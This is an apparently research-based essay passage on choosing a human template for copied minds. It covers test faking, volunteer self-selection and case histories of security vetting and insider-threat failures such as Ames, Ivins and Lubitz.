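An average correlation can hide what happens among the top scorers. Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) point out in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* that even if only 5% of applicants fake their answers in an extreme way, they could make up a substantial number of the top scorers. The correlation across all applicants would barely change, because it mostly reflects the other 95%, but it could fall almost to zero among the people the employer might hire.

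Rosse and colleagues compared the personality test answers of 197 applicants for seasonal work at a Colorado ski resort with those of 73 people who already did the same jobs and knew that their managers wouldn't see their answers. The applicants faked significantly more, and some faked so much more than others that it could affect who got hired. In the Los Angeles Times article *Who's More Motivated to Fake It on a Personality Test*, Rosse explained that the least qualified applicants benefit most from faking. A dangerous person who wanted to be the template for an AI system would likewise have the most to gain from it.

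Now suppose that 45 of the 1,000 candidates are dangerous and that a quarter of them, about 11 people, fake well enough to reach the top bracket, the range of scores that only the best 1% of honest candidates reach. If no harmless candidate fakes, the bracket also contains about ten honest people, nearly all harmless. If the laboratory can't tell the people in the bracket apart and picks one at random, it has roughly an even chance of picking a faker.

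Even one successful faker would make up an eleventh of the bracket, or 9%, twice the risk of choosing a candidate by lottery. A laboratory that always chose the highest scorer could do worse, because a faker who gives the ideal answer to every question will outscore any honest person who admits to a fault.

The least realistic assumption is that harmless candidates never fake. If some of them do, they dilute the dangerous ones:

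| Harmless candidates who fake their way into the top bracket | Share of the bracket who are dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 25%, the same as the dangerous candidates | 4.4% |

The test does harm when dangerous people are much more likely than others to fake successfully. If everyone is equally likely to, it becomes nearly useless but harmless. Dark traits are only modestly correlated with willingness to fake, so 53% is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Nobody has measured how often dangerous people get the very best scores when the prize is as large as becoming a template.

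A laboratory can protect itself by using the scores only to reject people. The next table uses the same 1,000 candidates and the same test, with a correlation of 0.3. In the last column, 11 dangerous candidates fake perfectly and no harmless ones do.

| How the laboratory chooses | Risk if nobody fakes | Risk with the fakers |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all candidates | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| At random from those who score better than average | 2.3% | 3.9% |
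| At random from the top bracket | 0.5% | 53% |

Rejecting the worse half loses most of the benefit of ranking, but it is still slightly better than a lottery, even with the fakers included. It also leaves about 500 people, and the laboratory can choose among them using evidence that is harder to fake.

### Harmless people who fail

One objection to screening is that it wrongs people who have done nothing. In the illustration, 1,910 harmless candidates fail so that the laboratory can avoid 360 dangerous ones. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* describes a similar complaint about assessing psychiatric patients: violence is so rare among them that even a very accurate assessment would lead to restrictions on many people who would never have hurt anyone.

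Being under suspicion can do lasting damage. According to the National Research Council, the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases that left officers in effect suspended, some for years. Mistakes may also be more common for stigmatised groups. The Council cites evidence that truthful members of these groups can react to a polygraph as examiners expect liars to.

People usually reply that some roles are important enough to justify the unfairness, and the Council's own reasoning partly supports this. The Council notes that missing a dangerous person is a more serious error the more damage she could do, while a false alarm is generally less serious before someone has the job than after years of training. Both points favour strict screening of templates. Nobody builds a career expecting to become one, and a laboratory can turn a candidate down without calling her a psychopath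 or telling anyone her score.

The test also rejects more harmless people as more people take it. With 100 candidates to be the template, the test in the illustration would reject about 19 harmless people. If a company used it on 10,000 raters, 1,910 harmless people would lose work for little or no benefit to the model. The unfairness would be worse if every company used the same test, because a harmless person who failed it once would probably fail it everywhere.

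High stakes don't make the test better, though. The Council points out that they also increase the incentive to use countermeasures, so candidates will try hardest to defeat strict screening in the roles where it is easiest to justify.

### Screening as a weapon

The people in charge of screening might deliberately use it against their opponents, as Althaus and Baumann fear governments would. Recent reports about the FBI suggest how this could happen with an existing test, the polygraph. In *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, Marcus relays accounts given to The New York Times that the bureau had used polygraphs on dozens of its staff. Examiners reportedly asked one senior employee whether he or she had said anything negative about the director, Kash Patel. Patel told the Senate in May 2026 that he doesn't order polygraph tests, but several people familiar with recent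 tests told The New York Times that he had ordered them, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

Officials can also excuse their allies. Defense One (2025) reported that Patel granted waivers to two officials who hadn't cleared their polygraphs, allowing them to get high-level security clearances. One source knew of only a single waiver in seven years under an earlier director, for an outside expert whose result was inconclusive.

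High stakes also make control of the screening more valuable, so they are a poor answer to this objection. Whoever can fail a template candidate for disloyalty, or pass a friend, can influence what the copies will be like. A base rate of 4.5% makes the abuse easier to hide, because if a test wrongly flags a fifth of harmless people, whoever runs it has a respectable reason to reject many critics. A laboratory could make abuse harder by fixing the questions and the cutoff before anyone applies, having outsiders score the answers without seeing names, and barring its own executives from granting waivers.

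## Do the wrong people put themselves forward?

The 4.5% figure for dangerous people comes from studies of adults in general, but a laboratory would be testing people who had asked to become a template. People who apply for a role can differ from those who don't, which is called self-selection. If dangerous people are keener than others to apply, they will make up a larger share of the candidates, and more of them will get through any test.

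People with dark traits might want power more than others do, apply for it more often, or do better with selectors once they apply. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A callous person may want power but never apply for it, or apply repeatedly but interview badly.

### Wanting power

*What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study in which people with any of the four dark traits tended to want power more, especially those high in narcissism or psychopathy. In other research it cites, narcissistic people were more willing to engage in office politics and thought they were better at it, and Machiavellian people cared more about wealth, fame and image. The evidence on sadism is weaker, because sadists often have other dark traits that may explain their interest in dominance.

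Some dark traits are linked to wanting power partly by definition. Althaus and Baumann describe Machiavellianism as including an obsession with power or wealth, and narcissism as including an obsession with fame or power. If a questionnaire counts ambition towards the score, high scorers will naturally be ambitious. For the callous side of psychopathy, which should worry a screener most, *What is malevolence?* says only that a link with wanting power is likely.

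In a study of uploading itself, *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) found that people high in Machiavellianism were more likely to approve of the technology. They conclude that antisocial people might adopt it disproportionately. That goes further than the result, because people can approve of a technology without wanting it for themselves, just as many approve of organ donation but never sign up.

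### Who answers an advertisement

The best-known experiment on who volunteers grew out of an argument about the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which male students played guards and prisoners. The researchers stopped the mock prison after six days because some of the guards had become sadistic. Textbooks often cite the Stanford experiment as evidence that a bad situation can make ordinary people cruel, but the students had answered an advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life", which ordinary people might not have done.

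In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, the manuscript of a paper published in 2007, Carnahan and McFarland tested this by advertising in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee. Every advertisement offered men $70 a day to take part in a psychological study lasting one to two weeks, but only some included the words "of prison life". Applicants filled in personality questionnaires and then learned there would be no mock prison.

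The team first rejected 48 applicants who reported, for example, mental health problems, relatives with criminal convictions, or more than one theft or fight since the age of 13. That left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other study. On average, the prison volunteers were more aggressive, authoritarian, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and more in favour of some groups dominating others. They also scored lower on empathy and altruism. The background check had not removed these differences, which is discouraging for a laboratory that relies on clean records.

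Most of the prison volunteers' average scores were near the middle of the scale, and the largest gap between the groups was 0.68 points on a five-point scale. When the team tried to work out from the scores who had answered which advertisement, it correctly placed 57 of the 61 ordinary volunteers but only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers. Nearly half of the prison volunteers therefore scored like the ordinary volunteers, and may have just wanted the money.

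A small difference in average scores can make a large difference at the extremes. Suppose scores for a dark trait follow a bell curve and a laboratory worries about the worst 4.5% of the public. If volunteers average half a standard deviation worse than the public, 11.6% of them will score in that range.

The prison volunteers might have been posing as tough because they thought the study needed tough men. To check, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to answer as if they were applying for one study or the other. The two groups' answers didn't differ on any of the seven traits, so posing probably wasn't the explanation.

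Researchers still dispute what caused the cruelty in 1971. Two of the original researchers published a critique in 2009, and McFarland and Carnahan replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009) that the experiment doesn't adequately account for who volunteers and whom the organisers select. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel argue instead, in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, that a toxic role is unlikely to make people cruel unless leaders persuade them that cruelty serves a noble cause. A laboratory can leave that question open because it needs only the narrower finding about who answered the advertisement, though that finding is based on just 30 men.

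Carnahan and McFarland also describe how two ringleaders of the abuse at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, had asked to work in the cell block where it happened. Their company commander, who had no experience of running prisons, agreed because both men had worked in corrections. He later testified that he had since learned that one of them had lost his previous prison job over similar behaviour.

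Volunteering can also favour kind people. In earlier research that Carnahan and McFarland review, students high in empathy were especially likely to volunteer for a community agency where they would meet people in need. People seem to volunteer for what suits them, so who offered to be a template would depend on how they imagined the role. One person might see it as a service to humanity, another as a way to escape death, and another as a chance to command ten thousand loyal copies of himself.

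### Dishonest students and government jobs

Government jobs offer chances both to serve the public and to take bribes, so studying who wants them helps show who seeks authority. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that Indian students who cheated on a simple task were more likely to want government jobs. Cheating on the same task also predicted corrupt behaviour by working civil servants. But neither a game openly about corruption nor questions about attitudes to it systematically predicted which jobs the students wanted.

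A Danish study found the opposite. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) studied students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. The students won money by guessing dice rolls, but they saw each roll before reporting their guess. Nobody could prove that a particular report was a lie, but a student who was right far more often than chance had almost certainly cheated. On average, students cheated about 42% of the time. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

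Pay seems to explain part of the difference between the countries. Danish government jobs pay less than private ones, while many poorer countries pay their officials more than the private sector does. The Danish team asked students to choose between their favourite public and private jobs at various imaginary salaries. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, students who still chose the public job cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for those who chose the private one. The gap narrowed as public pay rose, and once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more, the students who chose it cheated more than those who chose the private one.

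These choices were hypothetical, and only 29% of the invited students took part. But students' stated career preferences did predict the jobs of the 155 who had started work by the end of 2017. Denmark's very low corruption may put dishonest people off government work, but the experiment couldn't test that explanation.

Barfort and colleagues also mention a study of Indonesian students that found no link between taking bribes in a game and wanting a government job. So dishonest people don't seek authority everywhere. They seem to seek it where it brings rewards. A template's main rewards would probably be fame, influence and a kind of survival, and the Danish study didn't vary any of these.

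Rating an AI's answers offers no fame or authority, so there is little reason to expect callous people to seek it out. Generous pay might attract more people who care mainly about money, and some of them would do careless work, but a company can catch that by checking it.

### Getting chosen

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 studies and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they had. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite, although headlines sometimes report that one in five chief executives is a psychopath.

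A weak correlation between psychopathy and becoming a leader would make psychopathic people only slightly more common among leaders than in the population. Suppose that psychopathy and success in becoming a leader both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.1. If a tenth of people become leaders, the most psychopathic 4.5% of people would make up about 6.3% of leaders. The correlation would have to be more than 0.5 for them to make up a fifth.

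The average also combines different results for men and women. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms report that men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with them were less likely to get good ratings as leaders. Selectors may tolerate these tendencies in men but penalize them in women. A laboratory's interviewers could easily do the same, which is another reason to have people score evidence without knowing whom it describes.

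Narcissists also tend to become leaders. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) finds that narcissists' extraversion can explain this, and that they lead no better or worse than others. Outgoing people make a strong first impression, so a laboratory that chose its template after a few interviews would probably favour them too.

Lei, Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Do Chameleons Lead Better?*, combined 55 samples totaling 9,029 people and found that those who adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation are more likely to become leaders. They are also more effective leaders, so an employer may have good reason to promote them. But the same skill is a drawback in a template, because it makes the candidate harder to assess.

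Some studies measure people who have sought power and also won the approval of selectors. *What is malevolence?* cites one in which candidates for German state parliaments took a six-question test of D, the tendency that the dark traits share. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. This large gap might reflect who enters politics, whom the parties pick, or differences between politicians and students that are unrelated to power.

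### Wanting to be seen as good

A laboratory would probably describe the role as a chance to help humanity through a dangerous period. This should attract altruists, but it may also attract communal narcissists. Like other narcissists, they have an inflated sense of their own importance and a need for admiration, but they base both on being unusually caring. *What is malevolence?* suggests that effective altruism may appeal to them because it offers a way to be more important and more altruistic than almost everyone else. It also says that most people in the movement probably have weaker dark traits than average.

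Being chosen as a template would be an even greater compliment, because it would imply that the laboratory had examined thousands of people and found this one good enough to copy. Someone who needs to believe that about herself might want the role more than a modest person who would do it better.

The danger would come when someone disagreed with her. The essay describes a hypothetical narcissist who believes that only he can save the world, that his critics are stupid or immoral, and that he has every right to crush them. A copy with that attitude and great power could do enormous harm while believing it was helping.

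The essay mentions another reason an ambitious mission might attract the wrong people. People with stronger psychopathic traits tend to be more accepting of harming some people for a larger benefit, and a project to save the world may seem to offer many occasions to do so. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from either how many such people would apply.

A screener could ask former colleagues how the candidate behaved when someone else got the credit. That would be more useful than rejecting enthusiastic candidates, since altruists will be enthusiastic too. The laboratory could also promise never to reveal whose mind it had copied, which should matter more to someone who wants admiration than to someone who wants to help.

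### How self-selection weakens a test

Self-selection changes the odds that a candidate is dangerous before she takes any test:

odds among volunteers = odds in the public × (share of dangerous people who volunteer / share of harmless people who volunteer)

If dangerous people are about three times as likely as others to volunteer, the base rate rises from 4.5% to roughly 12.9%, the rate of psychopathy that Sanz-García and colleagues found among workers in certain organisations. Now give these volunteers a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. By Bayes' rule, the share of dangerous people among those who pass is:

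(0.129 × 0.2) / (0.129 × 0.2 + 0.871 × 0.8) = 3.6%

A laboratory that picked a member of the public at random, without any testing, would face a risk of 4.5%. Recruiting and testing volunteers would be only slightly safer. Without the test, the risk with volunteers would be 12.9%, so most of the test's benefit is in offsetting the risk added by asking for volunteers.

The comparison depends heavily on the base rate and the test, so the next table includes both ends of the 95% confidence interval around 12.9% and a weaker test with an AUC of 0.70.

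| Group tested | Dangerous before the test | Dangerous among those who pass the 80% test | Dangerous among those who pass the weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 4.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Volunteers, low estimate | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Volunteers, middle estimate | 12.9% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| Volunteers, high estimate | 24.7% | 7.6% | 15% |

With the weaker test and the middle estimate, volunteers who pass are more likely to be dangerous than untested members of the public. With the 80% test, this is true only if more than about 16% of the volunteers are dangerous.

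The 12.9% is only a stand-in for the rate among volunteers, because the people in those studies already had their jobs. The figure therefore mixes the effects of who applied, whom employers hired and who stayed. The three studies also used different instruments and cut-offs. The study of Australian purchasing staff counted people who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, 6.7% of the reference group would score that high.

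There is also some evidence against large differences between occupations. *Manifestations of dark personality traits in work contexts*, a study of people in Spain and Chile, found no significant differences between professions in harshness, impulsivity or emotional coldness. It could easily have missed real differences, because four of its six groups had fewer than ten people.

The 4.5% figure for the public is also uncertain, and it may be too high, which would make the volunteers look better by comparison. That average includes the same three workplace samples, along with many students. In community samples alone, the rate was 1.9%. If that is closer to the truth, an untested person picked at random would be about half as likely to be dangerous as a volunteer who had passed the test.

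### Drawing lots

The obvious way for a laboratory to avoid self-selection is to pick names at random from a population register and invite those people to become candidates, instead of asking for volunteers. No one could then get into the pool just by wanting to.

But people can refuse an invitation, so self-selection may return. Suppose 30% of dangerous people accept and only 10% of harmless people do. Then 12.4% of those who accept will be dangerous, which is nearly as bad as advertising. If 90% of dangerous people and 80% of harmless people accept, the figure is only 5%. A lottery therefore works well only if most people say yes, and most people would probably refuse to have their brains sliced up and copied. Governments avoid this problem with juries by making service compulsory, but copying someone's mind against her will would be a serious wrong in itself.

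A lottery would also usually pick someone without special skills. That might be acceptable for a template meant to represent ordinary human judgment, but not for one whose copies are supposed to do difficult research. The laboratory could instead draw lots among people who already have the skills, such as everyone who has published in a particular field. This probably wouldn't make the pool less honest. Among students in Denmark, grades had no detectable relationship with cheating, and Hanna and Wang report that choosing applicants for ability wouldn't change how prone to corruption they were on average. But the smaller the field, the fewer refusals the laboratory could tolerate.

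### Asking for nominations

The laboratory could also ask people to nominate someone they trust, and exclude anyone who nominates herself. This sacrifices less skill than a lottery, because colleagues know who is good at the work. It would also bring in modest people who would never apply.

Nominations have the same weakness as promotions, though. Nominators may choose whoever impresses them, and an ambitious person can quietly ask friends to put her name forward, so it matters a great deal who nominates. *What is malevolence?* describes a study in which psychopathic managers got negative reviews from their subordinates but sometimes high appraisals from their own supervisors. Landay and Harms also found that employees strongly disliked leaders with psychopathic tendencies. A laboratory should therefore ask people who have worked under a candidate, and give little weight to praise from her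 bosses.

Consent is still a problem, though a smaller one than with compulsory service. Someone whose admired colleagues have all named her as the person to copy may find it hard to refuse. The laboratory could reduce the pressure by approaching her privately and never telling the nominators whether she agreed.

### Making the role less attractive

The Danish results suggest another approach, which is to remove whatever attracts the wrong people. Lower pay would help deter those who mainly want money. It wouldn't necessarily make applicants much less skilled, since the students who preferred lower-paid government work had grades as good as the others'. But people with valuable skills and families to support might turn down a role that paid almost nothing.

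Pay is unlikely to be the main attraction of becoming a template. The laboratory could deter people who want fame by keeping the template's identity secret, and people who want power by giving her and her copies no say in how the project is run. A communal narcissist might still accept these terms gladly, because she could see the sacrifice as further proof of her goodness.

These conditions also become harder to justify as they get stricter. A candidate can agree to give up money and credit for herself, but if her copies are people, they will have to live under terms that only she accepted. The better candidates may refuse for that reason, leaving the laboratory with people who care less about what happens to the copies.

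## What has security vetting caught and missed?

Governments have spent decades vetting people, most of them applicants, for jobs in which one person could do enormous damage. Their record is the closest thing to a test of high-stakes screening. The comparison is imperfect because vetting officers mainly look for spies, debtors and unstable people, while a laboratory choosing a person as a template for an AI system should also worry about cruel people who are loyal and solvent.

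### What a clearance involves

In the US, an agency first works out how much damage someone in a position could do, which determines how closely it investigates the applicant, according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. For a top-secret clearance, the applicant fills in a long form, the SF-86, about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators compare her answers with official records, interview her, and talk to people who know her. An official then weighs the results under 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and personal conduct.

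The guideline on psychological conditions comes closest to covering dark traits, because its warning signs include manipulative, exploitative and persistently deceitful behaviour. According to Jones's *Security Clearance Psychological Evaluations*, officials can raise a concern without a diagnosis, but they can't hold counselling alone against an applicant. Officials normally turn down anyone who refuses an evaluation without good reason. But agencies generally order evaluations only when something in the file worries them, so a callous person with a clean file may never be evaluated.

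Britain's highest levels of vetting include an interview about "all aspects of your life", according to guidance from United Kingdom Security Vetting (2022). The vetting officer must judge whether the applicant might become a security risk and whether she could cope with the access. Applicants can bring a friend, though most prefer to discuss such private matters alone.

Nuclear reliability programmes go further, because they keep testing people who already have the job. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers staff who handle nuclear weapons or the material for making them. These staff need the department's highest clearance, and every year they have a medical assessment, an interview with a psychologist and a review by their supervisor. They also take a written psychological test when they join and every third year after that, along with random drug and alcohol tests.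 Supervisors and colleagues must report worrying behaviour, and a manager can remove someone from the work immediately while others investigate.

### A spy before she was hired

Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses intelligence for the US military, hired her in 1985. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) dates her recruitment to 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She worked as a DIA analyst for 16 years and won several awards, including one presented by the second-highest official in US intelligence.

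The DIA vetted Montes before giving her access and reinvestigated her in 1991. She passed a polygraph in 1994, reportedly after the Cubans had taught her how. As a graduate student she had openly opposed American policy in Central America, as had many loyal citizens. In 1996 a colleague told security staff that he suspected her. Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who interviewed her, recalls in his book *True Believer* (2007) that he found nothing definite and dropped the matter. He thought of her again in 2000, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent.

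Montes spied for almost no money and told the court that she had obeyed her conscience. She resembles the kind of fanatic that a test for dark traits would probably miss. Questions about her beliefs might not have exposed her either, because she was willing to lie about them.

Vetting may have worked better against Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American who took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to the CIA in 2007. During the CIA's checks he lied about his contacts with them, and he never got the job. In 2010 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass secrets to China. But the government hasn't said what first made it suspicious, so something other than the checks may have helped expose him.

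### Twenty-two years before the first betrayal

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA full-time in 1962 and, by his own account, first thought of selling secrets between December 1984 and February 1985. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that he passed his entry polygraph, during which he admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a shop's delivery bicycle. His background investigation finished in May 1962 and found nothing negative in police records, although Washington police had arrested him for intoxication in April.

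Before training him to recruit foreign agents, the CIA also gave him a psychological assessment. He did badly because he seemed to be an intellectual and a loner. The CIA trained him anyway, and his trainers eventually rated him as strong. The psychologist had doubted his ability to charm strangers but had not identified a risk of betrayal.

The later warnings were clearer. Ames got very drunk at two office Christmas parties, and each time security officers put a note in his file that his supervisors apparently never saw. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. The CIA Inspector General found that colleagues noticed his drinking and sloppiness but often tolerated them because they didn't think such habits were unusual in an officer whose career had stalled. The Moscow Times' *Ames Case* quotes the Senate committee's report as calling the CIA "excessively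 tolerant" of serious misconduct.

Ames began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985 and exposed nearly all of the CIA's Soviet sources, many of whom were executed. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague reported his sudden wealth that year, but the one officer examining his finances had other duties, and the inquiry stalled for almost a year. A new background investigation raised further questions about his spending. Nobody told the polygraph examiners about them, and Ames passed the test in April 1991, as he had in 1986. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

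The CIA Inspector General blames the failure to share information more than the polygraph tests themselves. That may be generous to the polygraph, since the evidence that it works for screening is weak. But uncovering the information about the house didn't require a test, and that information was better evidence of espionage than his drinking. The Inspector General points out that drinking can't predict espionage, because spies are so rare and heavy drinkers so common.

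Ames said he spied because he was desperate about debts from his divorce and his new partner's spending. He also said he believed the rules that governed others didn't apply to him. If that is true, he may have believed it long before he had the debts. A test for narcissism in 1962 might have detected this belief, but it would also have flagged many officers who never betrayed anyone.

### What the doctors knew

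Bruce Ivins was an Army microbiologist who worked with anthrax at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five people. Ivins killed himself in 2008, when the FBI was close to charging him, so the case against him never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences committee later concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax had come from. But nine experts whom a federal judge authorised to study his psychiatric records supported the FBI's view that he was responsible.

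According to Lawfare, the panel found that Ivins's "decades-long history of mental problems" should have kept him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous germs. He had told mental-health professionals about burglaries he had committed, and in 2000 he wrote to a former colleague about episodes of depression and frightening paranoia. The Washington Times (2011) reports that he left his mental illness off his medical forms and that officials didn't follow up on his troubling behaviour. The panel concluded that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record" if anyone had pursued it (quoted by Good Morning America).

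The checks were loose even after the attacks. The Army gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, and it didn't have to reinvestigate him until 2009, an Army spokeswoman told CBS News. The Army took away his access to the strain of anthrax used in the letters only after the FBI had searched his house in 2007.

The panel knew whom the FBI blamed before it reviewed the file, which makes any warning look more obvious than it was. None of its members believes that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). They based their case on things Ivins had said and done, and a personality questionnaire doesn't collect that kind of evidence.

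On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the final report by the French accident investigators, the BEA (2016), he had broken off his flight training in 2008 because of severe depression. In 2009 aviation doctors certified him fit to fly again, on the condition that the certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. They renewed it every year.

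Lubitz's symptoms returned in December 2014, five months after his last medical. He saw several private doctors, and two weeks before the crash one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended a psychiatric hospital. None of them alerted the aviation authorities. The BEA found that German rules were unclear about when a danger to the public outweighed a patient's privacy, and doctors who broke confidentiality risked prosecution. Lubitz didn't tell his employer either. He was afraid of losing his licence, and his insurance would have replaced only a small part of his income.

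Most people with depression never hurt anyone else, so banning them all from flying would be cruel and would teach pilots to avoid doctors. A laboratory that rejected every candidate who had seen a psychiatrist would likewise discourage candidates from seeking treatment. It would do better to ask what a candidate has done to other people, and to make sure that admitting to an illness doesn't end her livelihood.

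### A leaker whom people still argue about

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a huge number of secret documents about American surveillance. He had previously worked for the CIA, where his managers had concerns about him. According to the House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review of the case, the CIA recorded a warning in a database that other agencies could consult, but only after the NSA had already looked him up. The database could not alert the NSA to the change.

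A private firm carried out Snowden's reinvestigation in 2011. The Wall Street Journal (2013) reported that an official review faulted the firm for failing to check his account of an earlier security violation, and for getting little from anyone who knew him except his mother and his girlfriend. A laboratory that plans to call a candidate's acquaintances could repeat the second failure if it stops at the ones who are easy to reach.

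The committee portrays Snowden as a resentful employee and says he began downloading documents in bulk two weeks after a reprimand for quarrelling with managers. He says he was exposing illegal surveillance, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the phone-records programme he revealed had broken the law. A screener who valued loyalty above everything might have been right to reject him, but would also reject people whose conscience a laboratory might want in a template, since an AI system might receive a monstrous order and someone who would never disobey an employer is a poor model for refusing it.

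### Dangerous when hired, or later?

The *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, collected more than 120 cases of insiders, people who misuse access that an organisation gave them. Most cases were leaks, frauds or thefts rather than catastrophes. About 6% of the insiders had joined intending to do harm. In 76% of cases, the insider decided to misuse their access after joining, without outside prompting, and in about 15%, someone else recruited or exploited an employee.

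The US government's studies of espionage also show how much a check on applicants can miss. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) examined 173 Americans who had spied or tried to since 1947. Of those who began after 1990, two-thirds had volunteered and 80% received no payment. Thirty-seven percent had no clearance, so even a perfect clearance system would not have stopped them.

These studies record when someone decided to do harm, but not when she became the kind of person who might. An employee who turned to theft after ten years may always have lacked scruples and only just found a buyer, or she may have been decent until a divorce, a grievance or an illness changed her. A good enough test before hiring could in principle catch the first kind of employee, but not the second, because she changed only after she was hired.

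Of the five people discussed here whose cases were examined by official inquiries, only Montes clearly intended harm when she joined. Ivins and Lubitz had histories of serious mental illness, though Lubitz had recovered for several years between episodes. The evidence about Ames and Snowden is mostly from later in their careers. Repeated checks would help with people who change after they join, which is why the nuclear programmes use them. But if a person's mind is scanned as a template for an AI system, the checks on that person would have to stop at the scan.

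### Why organisations ignore warnings

The political scientists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan (2014) collected failures of this kind in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. They focus mainly on nuclear facilities, but also draw on cases involving bodyguards, soldiers and casinos because nuclear operators seldom publish their mistakes. Their first three lessons are that managers assume a serious insider problem can't arise in their own organisation, that background checks won't solve the problem, and that people misread warning signs or fail to act on them.

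One example is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. A Senate inquiry in 2011 found that two officers who knew his extremist views had called him a "ticking time bomb", but his official evaluations were favourable and the Army promoted him. Removing an officer takes a great deal of work, and the Army was short of psychiatrists, so it was easier for his supervisors to let him move to another post.

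A laboratory preparing to scan one volunteer would be under similar pressure. If a former flatmate said the volunteer had been cruel, that would be bad news for everyone on the project, and each person could find a reason to discount it, such as that the flatmate is jealous, that it happened long ago, or that the psychologist has already passed her. Personnel security also has little prestige. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it "the Cinderella of protective security" and says leaders don't give it the right attention.

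Organisations sometimes discount warnings because earlier false ones did damage. In the 1960s the CIA's head of counterintelligence, James Angleton, was convinced that a Soviet spy had penetrated the agency, and his search wrecked the careers of loyal officers. Congress later passed a law to compensate some of them. The search also helped to protect a real spy, Ames, years later. The CIA Inspector General found that counterintelligence had still not recovered its standing within the agency when Ames was spying.

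A laboratory could decide in advance who looks into a warning, how quickly, and who can stop the work meanwhile. This would be more useful than telling managers to take every warning seriously, which would bring back the false alarms. In all five cases, a colleague, a doctor or another agency outside the chain of command knew something important before the harm ended. The laboratory could give such people one office to call, staffed only by people who won't benefit if the scan goes ahead.

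### The cases nobody sees

All of this evidence comes from people who were caught, and carelessness often made them easier to catch. Ames, for example, carried secret papers out of the building in shopping bags. A more disciplined spy might have retired undetected, and no inquiry would have examined his file. Dangerous people therefore probably give fewer warning signs than the famous cases suggest.

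Vetting's successes are just as hard to see. Some people never apply because they know they would have to answer questions about their debts or foreign friends. Agencies turn down others who might have done harm, but nobody finds out whether they would have, because they never get access. Roughly four million Americans hold clearances, and the known spies since 1947 number in the low hundreds. That could mean that vetting works very well, that few people want to spy, or that most spies are never caught.

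An agency can compare the files of known spies with those of colleagues who stayed loyal. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether Ames's drinking was a warning sign or just common among officers of his generation. The agency would learn more by letting in a random sample of the people it rejected and watching them, but no one would do that when the job involves access to nuclear weapons.

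### AI companies begin to vet

AI companies now have the same worries as intelligence agencies, mostly about theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a federal jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room that executives use. He is a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since 2025 and at Meta before that, according to his LinkedIn profile, cited in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026). In a court filing described in *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (ABC News, 2026), prosecutors say he exchanged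 frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture. He allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares vested.

Prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI has fired him but says it has no sign that he improperly accessed or took source code, customer data or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). No court has yet decided whether he is guilty.

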